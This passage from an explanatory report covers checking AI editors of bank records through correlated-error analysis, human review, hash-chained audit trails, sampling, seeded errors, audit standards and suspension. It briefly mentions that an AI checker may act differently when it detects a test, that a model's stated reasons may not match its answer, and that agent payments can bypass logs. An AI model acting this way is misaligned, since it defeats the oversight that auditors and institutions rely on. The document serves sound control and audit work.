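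To find individual shared errors, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close either probe had come to rejecting them. About 23% of the tenth closest to rejection were false, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. A bank that checks a sample of agreements could use such a ranking to choose part of the sample, if it has access to the models' internal activity, which vendors of commercial models rarely provide. It should choose the rest at random, because the ranking can miss confident errors, and the language models in the rubric study repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident ones.

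### Giving the checker different evidence

Kim, Goel, Kohli and their colleagues looked for differences between models that had all received the same questions. But an editor and a checker can also share an error because they share their inputs:

- **The source document.** Any system that reads only the loan amendment's PDF has to guess what 03/01 means.
- **Retrieved context.** If both systems search the same archive and it returns an outdated loan agreement, both will apply the old terms.
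- **The prompt.** An instruction that all dates are in American order will mislead any model that follows it.
- **The editor's reasoning.** A checker that first reads "the amendment takes effect on March 1" may look for support for that date and never consider another.

Members of an industry group said in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February that shared dependencies can cause correlated failures even when the underlying models differ.

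Suppose 1% of a bank's documents are ambiguous without the covering email, and every system that lacks the email picks the wrong reading. The editor and the checker also make unrelated errors on about 1% of the other documents. Each system is then wrong about 2% of the time, and both are wrong on about 1,010 documents in 100,000. Their errors therefore have a correlation of about 0.5, even if the two models have nothing else in common. Replacing the checker with another company's model that also lacks the email would leave about 1,000 of those joint errors. Giving the existing checker the email would cut them to about 20.

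The example assumes that the email settles the question and that the checker uses it properly. Emails can be wrong too, and an American lawyer working in London might write the month first. Besides giving the checker more evidence, the bank can, at no extra cost, withhold the editor's entry and explanation until the checker has recorded its own answer.

Fixed code that recalculates an entry doesn't make the errors typical of language models. Code that multiplies the loan balance by the rate and the number of days will catch a model's arithmetic mistakes. But if the AI editor entered the wrong start date in the contract database and the code takes the date from there, it will confirm the wrong amount. Code that reads the date from the document itself is limited to the formats its programmer anticipated. When the format is unknown, a well-written program stops with an error message so that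 someone can look at the document, but a badly written one skips the check.

Code can also inherit an error from its specification, as Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests. Suppose the contract calculates interest on a 360-day year, but the bank's written procedure uses 365 days. An editor that follows the procedure and a program based on it will calculate the same wrong interest, to the cent. Comparing their results won't reveal the error, so someone who knows the contract has to review the procedure.

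### People who see the AI's answer first

A human reviewer has different training from a language model and can phone the borrower. Much of this advantage disappears if the reviewer starts from the model's answer. Suppose an accountant working alone would catch 98% of the editor's errors, but accepts half of the proposed entries without opening the document. The accountant would then catch 49% of the errors, the same share as a second model with a correlation of 0.5.

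Medical research gives some idea of the size of the effect. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The drop was smaller but still large for the most experienced group, from 82% to 46%. Accountants may find it easier to overrule the software because they can consult a signed contract, while radiologists rating an image have no equivalent. But accountants also process far more items, and at a 2% error rate a reviewer will see 49 correct entries for every wrong one, so nearly all of their practice is in accepting entries.

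Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's can help them reject its mistakes. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI. Some designs made them decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. But the designs that reduced over-reliance most tended to get the worst ratings from participants, so an institution's staff would probably complain about them.

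If reviewers had to work out every entry from scratch, a bank would lose most of the benefit of an AI editor. It could instead hide the editor's answer on a random sample of entries and on all entries above a certain amount. Comparing the error rates reviewers find with and without seeing the answer would show how much they depend on it.

Banks still rely heavily on human review. In a survey of model risk professionals by ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, 71% said their institutions review and control AI by keeping a human in the loop. Only 22% mentioned testing whether outputs are reasonable, and 10% measured how often the AI makes things up. The survey didn't cover how many errors the reviewers catch. Among institutions that list AI systems separately from other models, 42% never validate the AI systems.

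Officials from the Bank of England and the FSB have warned that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want institutions to make someone responsible for the whole process. That is sensible, but that person will still need to know how often the process goes wrong, which requires finding errors that both the editor and its reviewers missed.

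### AI in the validation team

Banks' validators are starting to use AI, so the same model could end up both doing the work and checking it. Risk.net's *Bot's job?*, written before the current generation of models, reported that some quantitative analysts doubted whether banks' bots could validate their own models. The pressure to try has grown since then. At roundtables held by the Bank of England (2026), several participants said that traditional validation, which emphasizes understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

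Dorothee Ancira, head of internal validation at Santander UK, warned at an industry conference against "using exactly the same tools everywhere". She compared it to having one analyst do both first-line and second-line work, meaning both the business activity and the independent check on it. At Santander UK, conventional automation now gathers the information for a validation and drafts the first report, and the bank is considering where AI could help. Carlos Diaz of McKinsey said at the same event that many banks using conventional automation had reported validations 20% to 30% faster. Both are quoted in *Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, a sponsored article on Risk.net, and neither gave figures on how many faults the faster validations found.

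Ancira's comparison is apt, though two analysts who trained together and read the same file can also make the same mistake. A validation team that uses AI should find out which model the editor is built on, use a different one, and measure how many errors the two share. The editor's model may be difficult to identify. In the ProSight survey, only 2% of respondents said that vendors explain the hidden parts of their models very or extremely well.

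Even a bank that does all this can see only its own records. If several banks use editors based on the same model, each may misread British dates in the same way and still find its own books consistent. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members warned that correlated errors could spread gradually between firms and might show up only when someone compares the firms.

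## Auditing the system while it runs

If an institution has kept good records of each edit, it can compare a sample of live edits with their source documents to find errors that its AI editor and checker share. When it finds an error, it also has to stop the editor from repeating it and correct everything that depends on the incorrect entry.

### What the audit trail must hold

An ordinary database log might show that the rate on loan 20714 changed from 6.0% to 6.5% at 9:14 on 5 January 2026. That is enough to undo the change, but not to find out why the start date is wrong. An investigator would need a record like the following invented example.

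| Item | Loan amendment |
|---|---|
| Source document | The London law firm's PDF, without the covering email |
| Old and new values | 6.0%; 6.5% from 1 March 2026 |
| Model and prompt | The vendor's exact model version, and version 12 of the bank's prompt |
| Other material supplied | The original loan agreement |
| Checks run | Range check passed; second model agreed |
| Approver | None, because the editor committed the change itself |
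| Copies | ID numbers of the resulting entries in the servicing system, ledger and lien filing |

The first row explains the error. The bank's software never gave the editor the email, and the second model probably worked from the same PDF.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends keeping most of these items. Five accounting and auditing associations sponsor COSO, a private US body, and Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* calls COSO's framework the most commonly used for evaluating controls over financial reporting. COSO's list includes prompts, inputs, outputs, source references, model versions and confidence scores. For uses with a significant impact, it adds the model's settings and any plugins. COSO describes the goal as "traceability, not paperwork" and recommends matching the amount of documentation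 to the stakes.

The inputs and outputs of each edit are the most important things to log, because an investigator often can't rerun the edit. The vendor may have withdrawn the model, and the same model can give a different answer the second time. The AI system's explanation of an edit is worth keeping as a clue, but a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer.

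### Hash-chained logs

An audit trail is useless if someone can quietly rewrite it. A hash chain makes later changes visible. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different code, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the code before it:

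*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. Suppose that in April an employee changes the second entry below, so that the log gives the start date as 3 January. The codes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Log entry | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Loan 20713: address corrected | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Loan 20714: 6.5% from 1 March | a94d | 03f8 |
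| Loan 20715: maturity extended | 5b20 | e6c7 |

The altered entry no longer matches its stored code, a94d. Replacing that code breaks the match for the next entry, and so on to the end of the log. An employee who controls the whole log could recalculate every code in seconds, so the bank should send the latest code each evening to someone outside its control, such as its external auditor. If the auditor holds 5b20 and the log now produces e6c7 for the same entries, somebody has changed the log.

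In this example, the test would pass the log with the wrong date and reject the one with the right date. A hash chain shows that an entry hasn't changed since the software logged it, but not whether the editor read the contract correctly.

The log also can't reveal an edit that never reached it. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a study of payments by AI agents, compares pairs of histories whose visible reports are identical, although one history in each pair contains a payment that bypassed the system. Any rule based only on the reports must give both histories the same verdict. A bank therefore has to close every other route to the database, or at least compare the database with the log and investigate changes that have no log entry.

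### Record-keeping rules

The most detailed US rule on electronic audit trails applies to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023 they have been allowed to use an audit trail instead, according to the SEC's answers to firms' questions.

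Under the rule's text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the audit trail must include:

- every modification and deletion
- the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes a record
- "if applicable", the identity of the individual responsible
- anything else needed to keep the record authentic and to re-create the original.

The rule does not specifically mention a model version, a prompt or the document behind an entry. An AI editor isn't an individual, so a firm could argue that the identity requirement doesn't apply to the AI's edits. A careful firm would log the AI editor's ID and the name of the employee responsible for it. The recordkeeping system must also automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately.

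The rule for US futures exchanges comes closer to what an AI edit needs. According to the text on FindLaw, an exchange's audit trail must include original source documents, the unalterable, numbered records on which someone first recorded a trade's details. Neither rule covers a bank's ordinary loan files or a county court's docket, but either institution could adopt the same standard.

### Sampling live edits

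Reviewers often see only the cases that software has flagged. In one of COSO's examples, a reconciliation agent posts a match itself if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy, and it sends everything else to people for review. This is a sensible way to use reviewers' time, but they won't see the mistakes the agent makes with high confidence unless the company also samples the matches it posted.

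The same problem arises when a second model does the flagging. The earlier editor and checker each got 2% of 100,000 edits wrong, including 628 that both got wrong. If they make the same wrong entry whenever both err, they disagree on 2,744 edits and agree on the other 97,256, of which 0.65% are wrong. Reviewers who settled every disagreement correctly would fix 1,372 of the editor's mistakes but none of the 628 it shares with the checker.

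To find those, somebody has to open files on which the two systems agree. The chance that *n* randomly chosen agreements contain no error is 0.9935ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9935) ≈ 460.

If about 0.65% of agreements contain an error, checking 460 random agreements against the source documents gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes each, this takes about 77 hours. The calculation is the same as in the zero-failure rule for testing before launch, but here it is used to find errors rather than rule them out.

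A sample of this size gives only a rough error rate. The reviewers would find three errors on average, and three in 460 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 1.9%. But even the first error can help the bank find others in similar documents. If it involves a London law firm, the bank can immediately check that firm's other amendments.

A stratified sample divides the edits into groups and takes more from the risky ones. Suppose again that 1% of the edits come from British senders who write dates in figures, and that the editor misreads the ambiguous ones. A simple random sample of 460 would include only about five edits from these senders. The bank could instead take 60 edits from this group and 400 from the rest:

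| Group | Edits | Sampled | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British senders, dates in figures | 1,000 | 60 | 22 | 36.7% |
| All others | 99,000 | 400 | 1 | 0.25% |

To estimate the overall rate, the bank weights each group by its share of all edits:

0.01 × 36.7% + 0.99 × 0.25% = 0.61%.

Simply dividing the 23 errors by 460 would give 5%, about eight times too high. Stratification depends on somebody identifying the risky group first, so the bank also needs a reasonable sample of everything else.

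Auditors often use monetary unit sampling, which makes a loan's chance of selection depend on its dollar value. Suppose the edited loans total $500 million and the bank wants to check 100 of them. It lists the loans in order, picks a random dollar in the first $5 million, and selects the loans that contain that dollar and every five-millionth dollar after it. A $2,000,000 loan has a 40% chance of selection and a $50,000 loan has a 1% chance. Any loan of $5 million or more is certain to be selected, and a very large one may be selected more than once, which slightly reduces the number of files to check.

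If the editor has entered a $2,000,000 loan as $200,000, the loan's chance of selection falls from 40% to 4%. The bank should therefore take the weights from a source the editor can't change, such as the record of money it paid out.

None of these samples can reveal an edit that the editor should have made but didn't. In another of COSO's examples, an AI process used past invoices to record a company's expected costs. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly cost. The accountants noticed during their month-end review of unusual variances. To catch missing entries, reviewers should also pick some incoming documents at random and check that each one led to the right entry.

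### Seeded errors

Sampling live edits measures the errors that get past all the checks combined. To measure a single checker, a validator can copy a batch of records, plant known mistakes in the copy, called seeded errors, and count how many the checker finds.

The planted errors belong only in the copy, because an error in the live records could take effect before anyone removes it. A fake interest rate in a loan file might produce a bill, and a fake entry in a land register could change who owns a house. Airport security systems do project images of fake weapons onto scans of real luggage, but the software can remove the image as soon as the screener responds.

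Suppose a checker finds 45 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 90%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be noticeably different. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion *p* found in *n* trials, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If the same checker flagged 90 real errors in a month, a 90% catch rate would mean it missed 10. It would have missed about 24 at the low end of the interval and about 4 at the high end.

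These figures hold only if the real errors resemble the planted ones. If the 50 planted errors were 45 mistyped amounts, all caught, and five misread British dates, all missed, the catch rate would still be 90%, but the checker might be useless against the error the bank most needs to find. The validator should report the catch rate for each type of error separately and plant enough of each type to measure it. Five dates are too few, since a checker that finds a third of such errors would miss all five about one time in eight.

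Live sampling is the best source of new errors to plant, because it finds ones nobody had thought of. The validator should also make the copy look like ordinary work, because a human reviewer who knows a batch is a test will read it more carefully. An AI checker may also behave differently if a file's name reveals that it is part of a test.

### When auditors can rely on an earlier test

External auditors test a company's controls every year, but they don't always start from scratch. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. Appendix B of the PCAOB's *AS 2201* contains a provision called benchmarking, which differs from the bank supervisors' use of the word for comparing models. An auditor who tested a fully automated control in an earlier year may conclude that it still works without repeating that test. Two conditions apply:

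1. The company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective, and the auditor continues to test them.
2. The auditor verifies that the automated control hasn't changed since the earlier test.

If last year's auditor tested a program that calculates interest, this year's auditor may only need to confirm that nobody has altered the program and that its table of interest rates is still sound. The reasoning is that a program, unlike a clerk, doesn't get tired or careless.

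The PCAOB's benchmarking provision suits language models badly. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when program changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers modify the code. Customers can't modify a model on a vendor's servers, but the vendor can, possibly every month. Auditors can use a report of each program's last compilation date as evidence that it hasn't changed. For a hosted model, they may have only a version name, which is good evidence only if the vendor promises not to change anything under that name. The bank's staff can also change the editor's behaviour by rewording a prompt.

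An ordinary program that handles one transaction correctly will handle an identical one the same way, but a model may not, even on the same day. One correct result from a model is therefore evidence about its error rate, not proof that a control works.

The provision is still useful for the fixed code around the model. A gate that blocks any rate above 15% can be a good candidate for benchmarking even if the model behind it changes every month. This is a practical reason to put as many controls as possible in fixed code, and to retest the model in each audit period and after each update.

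*AS 2201* also requires auditors to test a control directly, because they can't infer that it works from finding no errors in the accounts. Xero's 96% accuracy figure relies on a similar inference, since it counts every line that users left alone as correct.

A company can use an AI system without relying on it as a control. COSO considers a company to be relying on the system when managers use its output as part of their evidence that a control works. Managers who approve entries using only the AI's matches are relying on it, and need to keep the prompt, the model version and enough evidence to support the control. If an employee redoes all the matches or a sample of them, the company isn't relying on the AI and may need less evidence. That distinction is reasonable, but the size of the sample and how the company chose it matter more than whether the company is classed as relying on the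 AI. A company that redid only ten matches out of 100,000 would learn almost nothing about the AI's accuracy.

### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Audit regulators have been slower than COSO to address AI. In November 2025, PCAOB member Christina Ho said that the board had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear guidance on validating models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The board got new leadership in early 2026 and asked the public what it should work on. Dozens of letters put AI near the top, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The board updated its agendas around the start of October (Hagy, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, 2026), but an agenda is still some way from a standard. CalCPA, the California accountants' society,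 says older standards largely govern AI tools in auditing.

The PCAOB's recent amendments to those standards (Federal Register, 2024) do help. They emphasise controls over information technology and specify how auditors should evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to the auditor, such as the London law firm's PDF. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

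In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, the main US accountants' body, issued a practice aid for auditors. *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the aid covers both companies' use of AI in financial reporting and auditors' own use of it. The aid advises auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI, including indirectly through departments outside accounting. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), it also discusses how AI differs from standard automation and how the differences may affect the auditor's assessment of risk.

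The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance in June 2025 on audit firms' use of AI. The Council's review of the six largest firms found that they did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. The guidance covers auditors' tools, so a British company has to look elsewhere for advice on checking an AI editor that posts to its ledger.

### Drift and suspension

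An editor can get worse because its vendor changes the model or because the documents change, and each cause needs its own check. The bank can run the same 50 documents with known answers through the editor every night, on a copy of the records. If the results suddenly differ, the system has changed. This test won't detect a new kind of document, so the bank needs the live samples for that.

COSO recommends tracking accuracy and the number of exceptions continuously, and watching for shifts in the system's confidence scores. It warns that continuous monitoring alone may miss a gradual decline, so it also recommends occasional separate tests. In one of its examples, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts, and a vendor's update made the text-recognition software worse. Quarterly monitoring caught the problem, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours.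 But because the checks were quarterly, the software could have been misreading contracts for nearly three months, and restoring the old version wouldn't correct the clauses already extracted.

Institutions should set the trigger for suspension before anyone is under pressure to keep the system running. Suppose a bank checks 100 random edits a week and the system's normal error rate is 0.5%. The table shows how often each trigger would cause a false alarm and how long it would take, on average, to detect a rise to 2%.

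| Errors in a week that trigger suspension | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| 2 | 11 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| 3 | 71 weeks | 3.1 weeks |

With a trigger of three errors, an editor that makes 2,000 changes a week would make about 120 mistakes before the alarm. With a trigger of one, the bank would suspend a normal editor every few weeks, and staff would soon ignore the rule. Two errors may be a good trigger for requiring human approval of every edit, and three for turning the editor off. A single error serious enough to affect a public register should trigger immediate suspension.

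According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that for more consequential uses, a bank may document and test how it would suspend a system, continue the work without it, and recover. Planning how to continue the work is easy to overlook, but a bank with no one left who can process loan amendments by hand will be very reluctant to suspend its AI editor.

Stopping the editor also doesn't recall what it has already sent. Nandi and colleagues give the example of an agent that requests a $200 hotel payment and receives no reply. The business pauses the agent, but the payment may still be in a queue, or may have gone through with only the confirmation lost. Their solution has three steps:

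1. The payment service records each payment in a journal before authorising it.
2. When the business wants to stop, the service closes the journal to new payments.
3. The service then establishes whether each payment in the journal went through or has permanently lost its authority to do so.

The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove that these steps account for every payment and prevent further ones. The service resolved 768 of 864 simulated cases and correctly left the other 96 open. The proof assumes that the payment provider reports truthfully and that nobody can pay by another route. For the loan editor, the equivalent of the hotel payment is the lien filing, which may still be in the registry's queue when the bank suspends the editor.

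### Repairing the records

Once the bank has found the wrong start date, it has to trace the copies. If each entry carries the ID of the entry that produced it, software can follow the links from the contract database to the servicing system, the ledger and the lien filing, and from there to bills and reports. It can't follow a figure that someone retyped into a spreadsheet, so staff also have to ask who uses the data.

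To find other loans with the same error, the bank also needs to check thousands of old edits against a rule nobody had thought of when the editor made them, such as "no ambiguous date from a British sender without a second source". Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested a way to do this with less computation. One model read the log of an AI agent's work once and wrote a short factual account. A second model then checked each new rule against the account without seeing the log.

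Across 900 logs, using short accounts of the logs was significantly more accurate than having the same model reread the full logs on four of eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the other four. Checking eight rules on the longest group of logs took about a fifth as much text processing with the accounts. But the accounts sometimes left out evidence from long outputs or the contents of messages. For example, the line "editor received amendment from law firm" would not help someone looking for a London address. A bank could use short accounts to decide which files to open first, but should keep the full logs.

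The bank should then correct each record with a new entry instead of deleting the old one. For February, an accountant would reverse the $9,205.48 of interest and enter $9,972.60, then correct the 29 affected days in January the same way. If the accountant deleted the original entries, the bank could no longer use the ledger to explain the bills the borrower had received and paid.

| Record | Correction | Who needs to know |
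|---|---|---|
| Contract database | A new version dated 3 January, linked to the old one | Lawyers and loan officers who used the terms |
| Servicing system | A bill for $1,562, unless the bank waives it | The borrower |
| General ledger | Reversing and replacement entries | Anyone who used the January and February figures |
| Public lien filing | A corrective filing, under the registry's own rules | Lenders and buyers who searched the register |

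Notifying people who read an incorrect entry is the hardest part because an audit trail records who changed an entry, not who read it. Access logs and lists of exported reports can help identify readers within the bank. The bank usually can't find out who searched a public register, which is a strong reason to have a person approve public filings before they go out, even if the AI editor commits everything else by itself.

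COSO recommends a log of each problem, its cause, the fix and the results of retesting. Identifying the cause takes care. Adding a rule about British dates would fix this error, but if the editor made it because it never received covering emails, it would go on making others. Before the editor regains permission to commit changes, the validator should test it on new amendments whose covering emails contain the only clue to the right entry.
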